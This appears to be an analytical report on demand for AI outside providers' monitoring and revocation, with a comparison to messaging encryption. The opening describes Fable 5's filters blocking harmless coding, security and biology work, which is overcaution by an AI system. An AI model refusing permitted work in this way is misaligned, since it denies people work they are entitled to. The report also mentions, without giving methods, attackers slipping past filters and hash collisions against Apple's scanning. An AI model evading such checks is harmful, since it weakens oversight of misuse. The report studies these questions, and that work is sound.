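Developers and researchers often encounter a provider's controls when a model refuses to do harmless work. Anthropic acknowledged such complaints on the day of the suspension, when it argued that Fable's safeguards were so strong that many users had complained they were "overly broad." The company was defending itself against the charge that the safeguards were weak, so its remark confirms that users complained but is poor evidence of how many did.

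Anthropic explained the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5*. Its filters block plainly dangerous requests, such as those to chain several software exploits together. They also block ambiguous requests, including many to find security flaws, because an attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing. Anthropic also blocks a safety margin of probably harmless requests around both groups, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still gets nothing useful. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

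Even an accurate filter blocks many innocent people when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would block about 100 harmless requests for every attack it stopped. Anthropic's account doesn't include Fable's actual false alarm rate.

The filter that helped bring Fable back flagged more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to refine it over the following weeks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes users complaining within days that Fable restricted their coding and blocked basic biology questions. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so Anthropic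 regained the right to offer the model partly by blocking help that many security professionals need. Moussouris had told Axios that defenders can't keep up with attackers unless AI models help them find flaws in this way.

People with this complaint oppose the automated part of misuse monitoring and the refusals that developers train into the model. They don't necessarily mind if the provider keeps logs or closes accounts. Better-run controls could satisfy most of those with legitimate work to do. For example, OpenAI's program for vetted security professionals removes most of the refusals they would otherwise meet when they ask for a working demonstration of a software flaw. Applicants must identify themselves and explain their work, which is reasonable for a security firm but harder to accept for a hobbyist, a student or someone who also wants privacy. People who intend harm would remain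 dissatisfied however well the filter worked, and they too can describe their requests as research.

### Institutions that want to set their own rules

The US military's dispute with Anthropic was about limits that worked as the company intended. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon responded by labeling the company a "supply-chain risk," which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court, Fortune (2026) reported. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the June export order.

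The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself which uses were acceptable. Better filters would not have resolved its dispute with Anthropic, because they would have blocked the same two uses more reliably. A provider can enforce limits on use only if it can see what a customer does and cut the customer off, so the Pentagon's position conflicts with both monitoring and revocation. But the Pentagon did not necessarily want AI that nobody could revoke. A provider willing to accept its terms would have been enough, and a buyer of that size has more power to obtain one than an ordinary business does.

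Foreign governments and companies worry instead that Washington could order an American provider to cut them off. Anthropic had already blocked access from China before June, but the export order went much further by treating allies the same as adversaries. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that several accounts considered the order the first export control aimed at specific AI models. It lasted less than three weeks, but officials did not present it as a mistake. One told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew that if they ignored the government's voluntary process, his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models.

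*Fable's Return and Fallout* concludes that other countries have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive partners. This is a prediction, and a government with that incentive may still keep buying the best American model because the alternatives are weaker or more expensive.

These buyers want protection from revocation by country, of which remote shutdown is the most extreme form. An American provider can't satisfy them by handling revocation or shutdown better, because it has to obey American law. Fairer procedures in Washington would reduce the risk, but foreign buyers would still depend on a decision made there. They may not object to safety controls as such, and a government would have the independence it wants if it held those controls itself. A government that runs an open-weight model in its own data centers can monitor its users, ban some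 of them and switch the service off, and may want to do all three.

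## How large is the demand, and how much of it is about price?

Use of open-weight models grew very quickly in 2026, probably mostly because of their low prices. By August these models handled 56% of the text passing through one large gateway for AI software but accounted for only 14% of the spending there. Self-hosting, which means running a model on one's own computer, is the only form of AI that providers cannot revoke at all, but hardly any of the figures cover it because it creates no bill or log at another company.

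### Three views of the market

The most detailed figures come from Vercel, whose AI Gateway lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Vercel measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026) and 36% in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*, 2026). Their share was 56% in August, with a one-day record of 62% on August 22 (Vaughan-Nichols, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, 2026).

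| Month | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of a closed token, compared with an open-weight one |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% | At least 3 times as high |
| June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 times as high |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | About 6 times as high |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% | About 7.8 times as high |

Vercel's customers are developers who chose a service that lets them change models with one line of code, so they probably switch to a cheaper model more readily than a firm that buys ChatGPT subscriptions for its staff. The monthly shares understate the open-weight share because they include only four Chinese labs (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and leave out other open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen. The spending figures are based on published prices, which may differ from what customers paid.

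The daily record should be interpreted more cautiously than the monthly averages. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) compares 62% on August 22 with 28.4% on June 24, but June 24 was a Wednesday and August 22 was a Saturday. Offices presumably send less work to expensive models on Saturdays.

OpenRouter, a larger marketplace of the same kind, had more than 5 million developers by December 2025 (Aubakirova and Midha, *State of AI*, 2025). Among its ten largest labs, closed models led open-weight models by 60% to 40% in March 2026, but by mid-June open-weight models led by the same margin (Dirac, *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share*, 2026).

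The investor Tomasz Tunguz gave a higher figure, 69.1% on OpenRouter, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026). He revised the page on August 31, but a copy from June 2 already has the same number. That copy predates by ten days the US government's order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, so the figure can't be evidence of a reaction to the order.

OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, considered using its data to measure open-weight adoption but decided against it. They found its user base limited and its figures skewed toward models that developers cannot easily get elsewhere. For example, someone who wants only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, and OpenRouter's rankings would not include that usage.

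Token counts also overstate how many people or tasks are involved, because a coding agent can use far more tokens on one job than a chatbot uses to answer a question. In July, the top five models on OpenRouter by weekly tokens were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Closed models still led in number of requests in June, when Google received 28.7% and Anthropic and OpenAI together received about another 20%, according to Shrivastava's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (2026). That lead has since narrowed, and DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on August 3, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

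Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, counts firms instead of tokens, and its figures are much lower. It tracks payments to model-serving platforms, which offer open-weight models among others. Of the firms on Ramp that spend on AI, 4.5% paid for such a platform in January, 5.8% in June (*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 2026), 6.1% in July (*Cracks in the AI Thesis*, 2026), and 6.4% in August (*Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026). The August figure is equivalent to 3.6% of all businesses on Ramp, compared with 43.8% that paid Anthropic and 39.8% that paid OpenAI that month.

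Ramp considers its measure too high because firms can also buy closed models through serving platforms. The measure could also miss some open-weight use. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines pays no serving platform, and if a company rents an open-weight model from Amazon or Microsoft, the charge may appear only as part of a larger cloud bill.

Vercel's 56% and Ramp's 6.4% can both be right, because a few firms buy most of the AI. In July the median firm on Ramp spent $11.95 per employee, while the median among the top 1% of spenders was about $8,000 after a later revision. Ramp found that users of serving platforms were concentrated among the firms that use AI most. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026), with data running to November 13, shows a similar pattern. Nine of the ten models used by the most teams came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. None came from DeepSeek, so each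 DeepSeek model reached fewer than 7% of teams, although the company's cheapest model alone had handled nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens in July.

### How much cheaper an open-weight token is

We can estimate the price gap from the June shares. Suppose customers bought 100 tokens for $100. The 29 open-weight tokens cost at most $4, or about 14 cents each, and the other 71 cost at least $96, or about $1.35 each. An open-weight token thus cost about a tenth as much as a closed one, or less. If these customers had paid the closed price for every token, their bill would have been about 35% higher.

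A saving of that size could explain a large shift even if no customer cared about privacy or independence. The income of OpenRouter, a marketplace that takes about 5% of what customers spend, is consistent with this. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's income per token fell by about 60% as developers replaced expensive models with cheaper open-weight ones for easier tasks. It also reports that usage of Chinese models rose sevenfold between March and August. Sacra sells investment research and estimated some of these figures.

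The tenfold gap is an average over different kinds of work, and many customers would save less by switching than it suggests. Much of the spending on closed models goes to Claude for difficult jobs such as coding, while much of the open-weight volume is simpler work on very cheap models. A customer with simple work could also choose a cheap closed model. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth of the gateway's average price per token and DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost a sixteenth, so the closed model was less than three times as expensive.

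Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) cites one comparison in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task, Claude Opus 4.8 used 41,000 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used 16,000. A customer who moves that task from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2 pays less per token but buys more than twice as many. The move also raises open-weight models' share of tokens by more than their share of work.

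Many customers who wanted to save money stayed with closed models. The average price firms on Ramp paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by late summer, and Ramp found that open-weight models were not driving the decline. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices, and firms had moved work to those companies' cheaper models. On Vercel's gateway, GPT-5-Nano accounted for 85% of the volume OpenAI gained in July. These customers remained subject to all three provider-side controls.

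Price also cannot explain why the shift came in 2026. Between May and September 2025, open-weight models had about a fifth of the activity on the platform that Mozilla examined and about 4% of the revenue. By the same calculation, closed models then cost about six times as much to use, close to the gap on Vercel's gateway in July 2026. The two platforms are not strictly comparable, but open-weight models were already far cheaper a year before they took the lead. The shift probably came because their quality improved. Tunguz found that open-weight use on OpenRouter jumped when new models came out and stayed higher after each cluster of releases.

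The most expensive open-weight models more than doubled their share of spending on Vercel's gateway in July. Nearly all the increase went to GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. These customers wanted a model good enough for harder work that still cost much less than Claude. If they had cared only about the lowest price, they would have stayed with DeepSeek.

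On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla lists as the first increase in an open-weight model's published price. Six days later, Vercel's gateway recorded its highest daily open-weight share. This is weak evidence that customers had reasons other than price to stay, because DeepSeek was still cheap. Even if the entire price of V4 Flash had risen 4.6 times, it would have cost less than a third of the gateway's July average. Customers may also need more than six days to switch.

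### Did the June suspension send customers to open weights?

The suspension of Fable 5, which lasted from June 12 to July 1, showed every customer that a government could take away a closed model within hours. If fear of revocation were a strong motive, open-weight use should have risen faster after June 12 than before, but the available figures show no such change.

The growth on Vercel's gateway began before the suspension. DeepSeek's share of tokens went from under 1% to 17% in May, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The total open-weight share was therefore at least 17% in May, so it gained at most 12 points in June. On June 24, twelve days into the suspension, it was slightly below the June average. It gained 7 points in July and 20 in August, after Fable had returned.

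Ramp's figures also show steady growth, with the share of AI-spending firms that paid for a serving platform rising by roughly 0.3 percentage points a month both before and after the suspension. Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, more than OpenAI's. If the suspension drove some firms away from Anthropic, enough new ones joined that its share still rose.

OpenRouter's weekly data allow a sharper comparison. *Quantitative Analysis* argues that GLM took market share from Anthropic while Fable was unavailable. Its table also allows a broader comparison between Anthropic and five Chinese labs known for open-weight models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai.

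| Week in June 2026 | Event | Anthropic | GLM | Five Chinese labs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | None | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 | Fable released, then suspended | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | GLM-5.2 released | 17.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | Suspension continues | 17.6% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

Anthropic lost about three points after the suspension, but the five labs together did not gain those points. Most of GLM's growth came while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent were losing share, so much of it may have come from customers who were already using open-weight models. OpenAI's share rose from 2.9% to 4.5% over the same two weeks.

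The zeros for GLM are also misleading, because the weekly table seems to leave out the older GLM-5.1, which processed about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of OpenRouter's traffic. Even if it were included, the five labs' share would still be slightly smaller in the last week than in the first.

GLM's daily figures show the effect of the suspension separately from that of the new release. On June 13, 14 and 15, the first three full days without Fable, GLM-5.1 ran between 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, which was less than usual. The first two days were a weekend, but Monday was low as well. Usage surged on June 16, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and by June 17 the two versions together were running 600 billion tokens a day. Customers who wanted any available replacement for Fable could have switched to GLM-5.1 over the weekend. Most of the demand seems to have been a response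 to a better and cheaper model, though some customers may have been waiting for one because Fable was gone.

Other changes that summer also make it hard to attribute the later growth to the suspension. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and until August 11 some Vercel customers could get DeepSeek V4 Flash at 90% off through the host Novita. Either could have raised open-weight use even if Fable had never gone offline.

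When Fable came back, its daily volume on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel took this to mean that the work had returned with different customers. But the share of new teams doesn't show how many of the original teams left. If 100 teams had used Fable in June, and all of them came back along with 900 new ones, nine in ten would still have been new.

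The suspension was a mild test of the fear of revocation. Customers had used Fable for only three days, and older Claude models kept working, so few businesses had to find another provider. Many businesses may have responded in ways that wouldn't show up in token counts, such as testing a backup model or asking for different contract terms. A better test would track firms' choices over several months and compare firms that had started to rely on Fable with similar firms that had not.

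### Whose servers the models run on

The gateways send requests to other companies' servers, so the growth in open-weight tokens is not growth in AI that providers cannot revoke. In Vercel's monthly figures, the four labs serve their own models, so a developer who switches to DeepSeek through the gateway still has a provider, though one that is easier to replace than OpenAI.

Independent hosts have grown quickly too. Constellation Research reported that Together AI's traffic rose from about 30 billion tokens a month to more than 400 trillion in nine months, and predicted that businesses would adopt open-weight models faster than self-hosting. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that another host, Fireworks, announced in the autumn that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models customized for its customers. Over a month, that would be nearly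 five times the 250 trillion tokens that Sacra estimated for all of OpenRouter. The public rankings therefore cover a small part of hosted open-weight use. Lambert, who collects these figures, called all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise".

Apart from price, companies may choose open weights because they can train the model on their own documents, which a general chatbot does not offer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a job it had previously given to Claude, and that the legal software firm Harvey built one on Kimi K3. Price was still part of the reason for Thomson Reuters, whose chief technology officer said that specializing an open model could produce capable AI at lower cost. A company can also be harder to cut off if it has the right to move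 its adapted weights to another host.

Large customers can protect themselves from one provider without using open weights. Vercel found that teams sending 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model on average, while those sending more than 10 million used 35. A team with 35 models can lose one and keep working, even if most of them are closed. The open-weight share does not measure this partial independence.

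Downloads come closer to measuring self-hosting. Longpre and colleagues studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day per model, because automated software downloads some files repeatedly. Among models released in the final year, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of any publisher, at 16.4%. It repackages models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on personal computers.

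Download totals are good evidence of interest in local AI, but they do not measure use. One person may delete a model after ten minutes, while a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of employees. The totals also include many small models that sort text or label images, which are not substitutes for ChatGPT.

### What developers say they want

The research firm SlashData surveyed about 1,400 developers for Mozilla in May 2026, before the suspension. Among developers adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both (SlashData, 2026). This overlap is more consistent with the gateway figures than with customers leaving closed providers.

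Among developers who chose open models, 30% gave lower cost as the main reason and 28% gave privacy, Shrivastava reported. Mozilla also found that 31% of buyers prioritized licensing terms and 26% ownership, both of which relate to independence. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, so it has an interest in showing strong demand. An earlier survey, McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, lists potential cost savings first among the attractions of open technology, followed by a better understanding of the model and developer interest.

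Privacy looks almost as important as price in these answers, but much less important in the spending figures. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Developers can say that privacy matters without spending anything, but acting on it may mean buying hardware and maintaining a model, which some who want privacy may be unable to afford. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named the difficulty of deploying them. Of those who used open models, 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% for closed models.

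Privacy can also count against open models. In the same survey, 26% of developers cited security, privacy or compliance concerns as a challenge. A hospital that runs its own model keeps patients' data away from OpenAI, but it must secure the machine itself. A company that uses an open-weight model on a Chinese lab's servers still sends its prompts to a provider, possibly one it trusts less than OpenAI.

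Gateway data must understate the privacy motive somewhat. A developer who cares most about privacy is likely to run a model locally or buy a sealed service directly, and so would not appear in Vercel's data. The remaining developers are willing to send their prompts to another company, so it isn't surprising that price matters most to them. The figures support a claim about hosted open-weight models but are much weaker evidence about people who run AI at home.

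Even purchase data may not show why customers avoid a model. Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses on Ramp bought from Anthropic in its first month back. Ramp blamed the model's price of about $10 per million tokens, twice that of OpenAI's best model, but Fable also required 30-day data retention at the time. Ramp's data can't show how many firms stayed away for each reason. To separate the two, a provider would have to offer similar customers the same model with and without retention, and vary the price difference between the versions.

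## What happened to safety when messaging was encrypted?

Messaging companies have already given up much of the access to users' conversations that AI providers still have. WhatsApp, Signal and Facebook Messenger use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device so that the people in the conversation can read it but the company cannot. In the first year after Messenger began to make this the default, its owner, Meta, reported millions fewer incidents of suspected child sexual abuse. The effect on scams, spam and harassment was probably smaller, because services catch much of that through complaints and suspicious account behavior. This history is weaker evidence of what customers want, because most people with encrypted chats never chose them.

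An encrypted messaging app is more like a sealed AI service than a model on a home computer. The company can't read the messages, but it still runs the accounts and servers, so it can ban a user or withdraw a feature. Its experience is therefore relevant to the demand for privacy from the provider, but hardly relevant to the demand for independence.

### What a service can still do

On an unencrypted service, software can check every message as it passes through the server. It can compare images with hashes of known abuse images, search text for signs of grooming, or look for links to scam sites. End-to-end encryption stops these checks because the server handles only scrambled data. Moderators can no longer open a conversation on their own initiative, and the company has no text to give the police.

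Users can still report a message, which sends a readable copy from their device to the company. The company also still has metadata, such as an account's age, where it connects from and how many messages it sends per minute. It can build limits into the app, such as how large a group can be or how many chats someone can forward a message to. The app can also examine content on the phone and warn the user without telling the company.

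WhatsApp relies on all of these. In 2019 it reported that it was banning about two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, more than three-quarters of them without a recent user complaint. In the first half of 2025 it banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centers. WhatsApp can detect a spammer's account from its behavior, such as messaging hundreds of strangers within minutes of signing up, without knowing what the messages contain. As with Anthropic's bans, there is no matching figure for the accounts WhatsApp missed.

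Limits on forwarding don't depend on suspecting a particular user. In January 2019 WhatsApp extended a limit of five chats per forward to users worldwide, and it said forwarding fell by about 25%. In April 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a long chain of forwards. Later that month it said the number of these messages had dropped by 70%. Both of WhatsApp's figures count messages, so they don't show how many fewer people saw or believed a false rumor. The limits also slow true news and jokes as much as lies, because WhatsApp can't tell them apart.

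The best comparison of detection methods is a survey that the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn ran in the spring of 2021. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) analyzes answers from 13 people who worked or had worked at online services, including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. For each of 12 kinds of abuse, they said whether their service found automated content scanning, metadata or user reports most useful.

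| Most useful method | Kinds of abuse |
|---|---|
| User reports | Harassment, hate speech, self-harm, terrorism, misinformation, adult pornography, phishing and malware, bots, copyright and similar infringement |
| Scanning | Child sexual abuse images |
| Scanning and user reports, tied | Grooming and other sexual exploitation of children |
| All three methods, tied | Spam |

Scanning did somewhat better among the nine services that used it. Those services also ranked scanning first for grooming and phishing, and metadata first for bots.

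With 13 respondents, one or two different answers could have changed several rows. Many respondents were Pfefferkorn's professional contacts, and the survey didn't define "most useful". A ranking also can't show how much a service would lose by giving up its second-best method. Suppose a service finds 60 harassment cases through user reports and another 30 through scanning. It would rank user reports first but still lose a third of its cases if it encrypted its messages.

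User reports also depend on a working reporting tool. Of the 12 services with in-app abuse reporting, only eight confirmed that users could use it to report child sexual abuse images.

### Child-abuse reports after Messenger's change

Stanford FSI's *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand* concludes from the survey that encryption hinders the detection of child sexual abuse images more than the detection of other harms. This harm also has the best public figures, because reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) are mandatory. US law does not require companies to search for the images, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) explains. The number of reports therefore depends on how hard companies look and whether they can.

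Meta began encrypting Messenger chats by default in December 2023. NCMEC counted 36.2 million incidents of suspected exploitation that year and 29.2 million in 2024, according to IBTimes UK. The 19% drop was the largest in any year since NCMEC began collecting reports. Meta accounted for 6.9 million incidents, nearly all of the net decline.

The drop looks bigger in accounts that count reports instead of incidents, because NCMEC began letting companies combine duplicate tips about the same viral content, and one report may now cover many incidents. Reports fell from 36.2 million to about 20.5 million, more than twice the decline in incidents. NBC News' *Child exploitation watchdog says Meta encryption led to sharp decrease in tips* (2025) adds that other companies also sent fewer reports. Their declines must have been small or offset by increases elsewhere, since Meta accounts for almost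 the whole net change.

The decline of 6.9 million reports covers all of Meta's services, so it doesn't isolate the effect of encrypting Messenger. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) cites an internal Meta analysis, disclosed in New Mexico's lawsuit against the company, which projected that default encryption could cut Meta's reports to NCMEC by about 65%. The actual decline was less than a quarter of the more than 30 million reports Meta's services sent in 2023. But Meta was still extending encryption to more Messenger users during 2024 and never made it the default on Instagram, so the forecast may have assumed a more complete rollout.

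According to another internal document, cited in a court filing that IBTimes UK quoted, Meta would have been unable to volunteer data to the police in 600 child exploitation cases, 1,454 cases of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), 152 terrorism cases and 9 threatened school shootings. These estimates count cases instead of reports. They are far smaller than the millions of reports, but in each case Meta had information for investigators.

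The total rose slightly the following year, to 21.3 million reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. That does not mean detection recovered, because two changes together added almost 2 million reports. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, obliged companies to report the online enticement of children, and reports of it more than doubled to 1.4 million. Amazon's AI division sent another 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in training data, none with information the police could use to find an offender or a victim. Since the total rose by only about 800,000, reports of everything else must have fallen by more than a million.

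In December 2020, with no change in encryption, EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services, removing the legal basis for companies to scan private messages voluntarily. Reports about EU countries fell by about 58% until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption the next year, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The people sending abuse images presumably had not changed their behavior that quickly, so most of the drop must have come from companies that stopped scanning.

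A fall in reports doesn't show that abuse has fallen. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures show only how much people and companies report, and NZ Herald contrasted Facebook's decline with independent data showing that online abuse was increasing. Not every lost report was a chance to help a child. Only 28% of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique, and the rest were copies. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. At that rate, 6.9 million lost incidents would have included about 17,000 urgent ones, though the rate for Messenger could have been very different.

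Encrypted services still find some child sexual abuse material. WhatsApp can't read messages, but it can check profile photos and group pictures, which it doesn't encrypt end to end, and users report what they receive. It sent NCMEC about 1.4 million reports in 2023. Facebook, where Meta could still scan most messages, sent about 17.8 million that year.

### Encryption by default and encryption by choice

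WhatsApp has encrypted all its chats since 2016 and now has more than 3 billion users. They got encryption automatically, in a free update that left the app working much as before, and most people use WhatsApp because their friends and relatives do. Its size shows that people readily accept privacy when it is free and automatic, but not that they would look for it or pay for it.

Meta introduced optional encryption for Instagram messages in 2023 and removed it on May 8, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*. A Meta spokesperson explained that "very few people were opting in" but gave no number. The company told users who wanted encryption to use WhatsApp.

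Sifaoui replied that Instagram's design made low uptake almost certain, because encryption was off by default and available only in some regions. The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), a pro-encryption alliance of more than 500 organizations and experts, added that users had to find it in the settings and turn it on separately for each chat, and that Meta did little to advertise it.

This is a good answer to Meta's argument, but it doesn't show that demand was high. Few people would have used such a feature whether or not they valued privacy, so the uptake figure is poor evidence either way. The people who cared most about privacy may already have been using WhatsApp or Signal for private conversations.

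Meta had other reasons to drop the feature. Gioino (2026), in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*, pointed out that without encryption Meta can scan messages, look for scams and comply more easily with police requests. On May 19, eleven days after the change, platforms had to begin complying with the Take It Down Act, a US law that gives them 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. Sifaoui acknowledged that nobody has established whether the law influenced the timing. Meta had also disclosed in December 2025 that it might use people's interactions with its AI tools in private chats to target advertising.

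TikTok has never encrypted its messages end to end and presents this as a safety feature. A spokesperson told Gioino that the lack of encryption makes the platform "undesirable" for people who would share illegal material. If that is right, some of those people have probably moved to encrypted apps, which would reduce abuse on TikTok more than it reduces abuse overall.

WhatsApp users had to make a deliberate choice in January 2021, when the app asked them to accept a new privacy policy. Many feared that WhatsApp would share more of their data with Facebook. Elon Musk told his followers to use Signal, a nonprofit messaging app that collects very little metadata. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people installed Signal about 7.5 million times in five days, more than 40 times as many as in the previous week. WhatsApp postponed the policy by three months.

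It is unclear how much of the rush lasted, because Signal doesn't regularly publish its number of active users and installs include people who opened the app only once. Many new users also kept WhatsApp, which grew from about 2 billion users in 2020 to more than 3 billion in 2025. The episode suggests that millions of people will install a more private service when something alarms them, as long as it is free and takes a minute to set up, but it doesn't show that they will leave the old one. Both apps already encrypted messages, so people were reacting to the sharing of data about them.

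### Scanning on the phone

Some companies and governments have tried to keep detection without giving up encryption. In client-side scanning, the phone checks content before encrypting it. Apple proposed a version for photos in August 2021. Before uploading a picture to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, an iPhone would have compared the picture's hash with the hashes of known abuse images. Apple could have opened the results only after about 30 matches on one account. A reviewer would then have checked the matches before Apple reported the user to NCMEC.

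Critics objected that a government could force Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as political images. Within weeks, researchers also created harmless pictures with the same hash as unrelated ones, so someone could trigger false matches on purpose. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

Apple kept a milder tool called Communication Safety, which warns children on their own devices about nude images. In *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, Tsai (2025) wondered whether this tool would meet the scanning rules that European governments wanted. A reader thought it would not, because it protects children from nudity, while the European rules are meant to catch adults who share abuse images.

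Security experts and child-protection groups still disagree about the principle of client-side scanning. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) cites researchers who argued in 2021 that it amounts to mass interception spread across everyone's devices. It also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, which says that matching known images is effective and protects privacy. The charity's claim is easier to defend for the matching itself than for the list of known images, because a phone's owner cannot inspect the list.

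In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced services to scan even encrypted messages. In November 2025, EU governments replaced the obligation with voluntary scanning in their version of the law, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. A temporary exemption had allowed companies to scan voluntarily since 2021, but the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it in March 2026 (Agence Europe's *Despite a last-ditch attempt by EPP group, European Parliament rejects extension*), and it lapsed on April 3.

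A replacement came before Parliament in July, under a procedure that required 360 votes to reject it. More than half of those voting opposed it, but their 314 votes were too few, according to EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026). Voluntary scanning became legal again on July 31 and will remain so until April 3, 2028.

Parliament added an exception. Under the text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), the rules don't apply to communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" cover a message that the phone has not yet encrypted, so EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, interprets the exception as excluding client-side scanning too. France accepted the text so that reports could resume, but complained in a statement to the Council that the wording was very broad.

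Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. In June they provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a document leaked on December 1 shows that Ireland, which is chairing the governments' side, has proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) cites a warning from the German Bar Association that this could permit client-side scanning, in which a company scans people's phones. Scanning would be voluntary under the proposal, so Signal could still refuse. Parliament wants detection orders that are compulsory for the company but target specific suspects.

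The next round of talks, on December 8, is supposed to be the last. Nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The Internet Watch Foundation, however, has urged Ireland to reach an agreement without delay (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). If the talks fail, the temporary rules and their exception for encrypted messages will stay in force until 2028.

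### What carries over to AI

Encrypting AI chats would cause almost the same loss of image detection as encrypting messages did. Almost all of Anthropic's child-safety reports come from software that examines images, and a provider would lose that source if neither its staff nor its filters could see uploads. It could still detect a banned user who opens many accounts, or an account that sends thousands of requests an hour, much as WhatsApp detects spammers.

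Defaults would probably have the same effect in AI as they did in messaging. Few people have sought out sealed AI services, but a large provider could give encrypted chats to hundreds of millions of users in one update, and most of them would keep the setting. Misuse monitoring would then weaken for everyone, including people who had never asked for privacy and people who wanted to do harm. Because a provider's choice of default could matter far more than its customers' preferences, the current size of the market for private AI is a poor guide to how many conversations providers will be able to read in a few years.

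AI users can also switch services more easily, because they don't have to persuade their friends to move with them. People leaving WhatsApp do, which may be why so many who tried Signal kept both apps. But WhatsApp users give up nothing to get encryption, whereas a private AI service may be slower, more expensive or less capable than the leading chatbots. Many people who dislike monitoring will accept it to get a better model.

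The most important difference is that a message, unlike a prompt, goes to another person. User reports came first for nine of the 12 kinds of abuse in Pfefferkorn's survey. They work when the recipient is the victim or objects to the message, as with harassment or a scam. When two people willingly exchange child abuse images, neither has a reason to report the other. Pfefferkorn didn't ask respondents to explain their rankings, but this is probably one reason scanning did so much better for those images.

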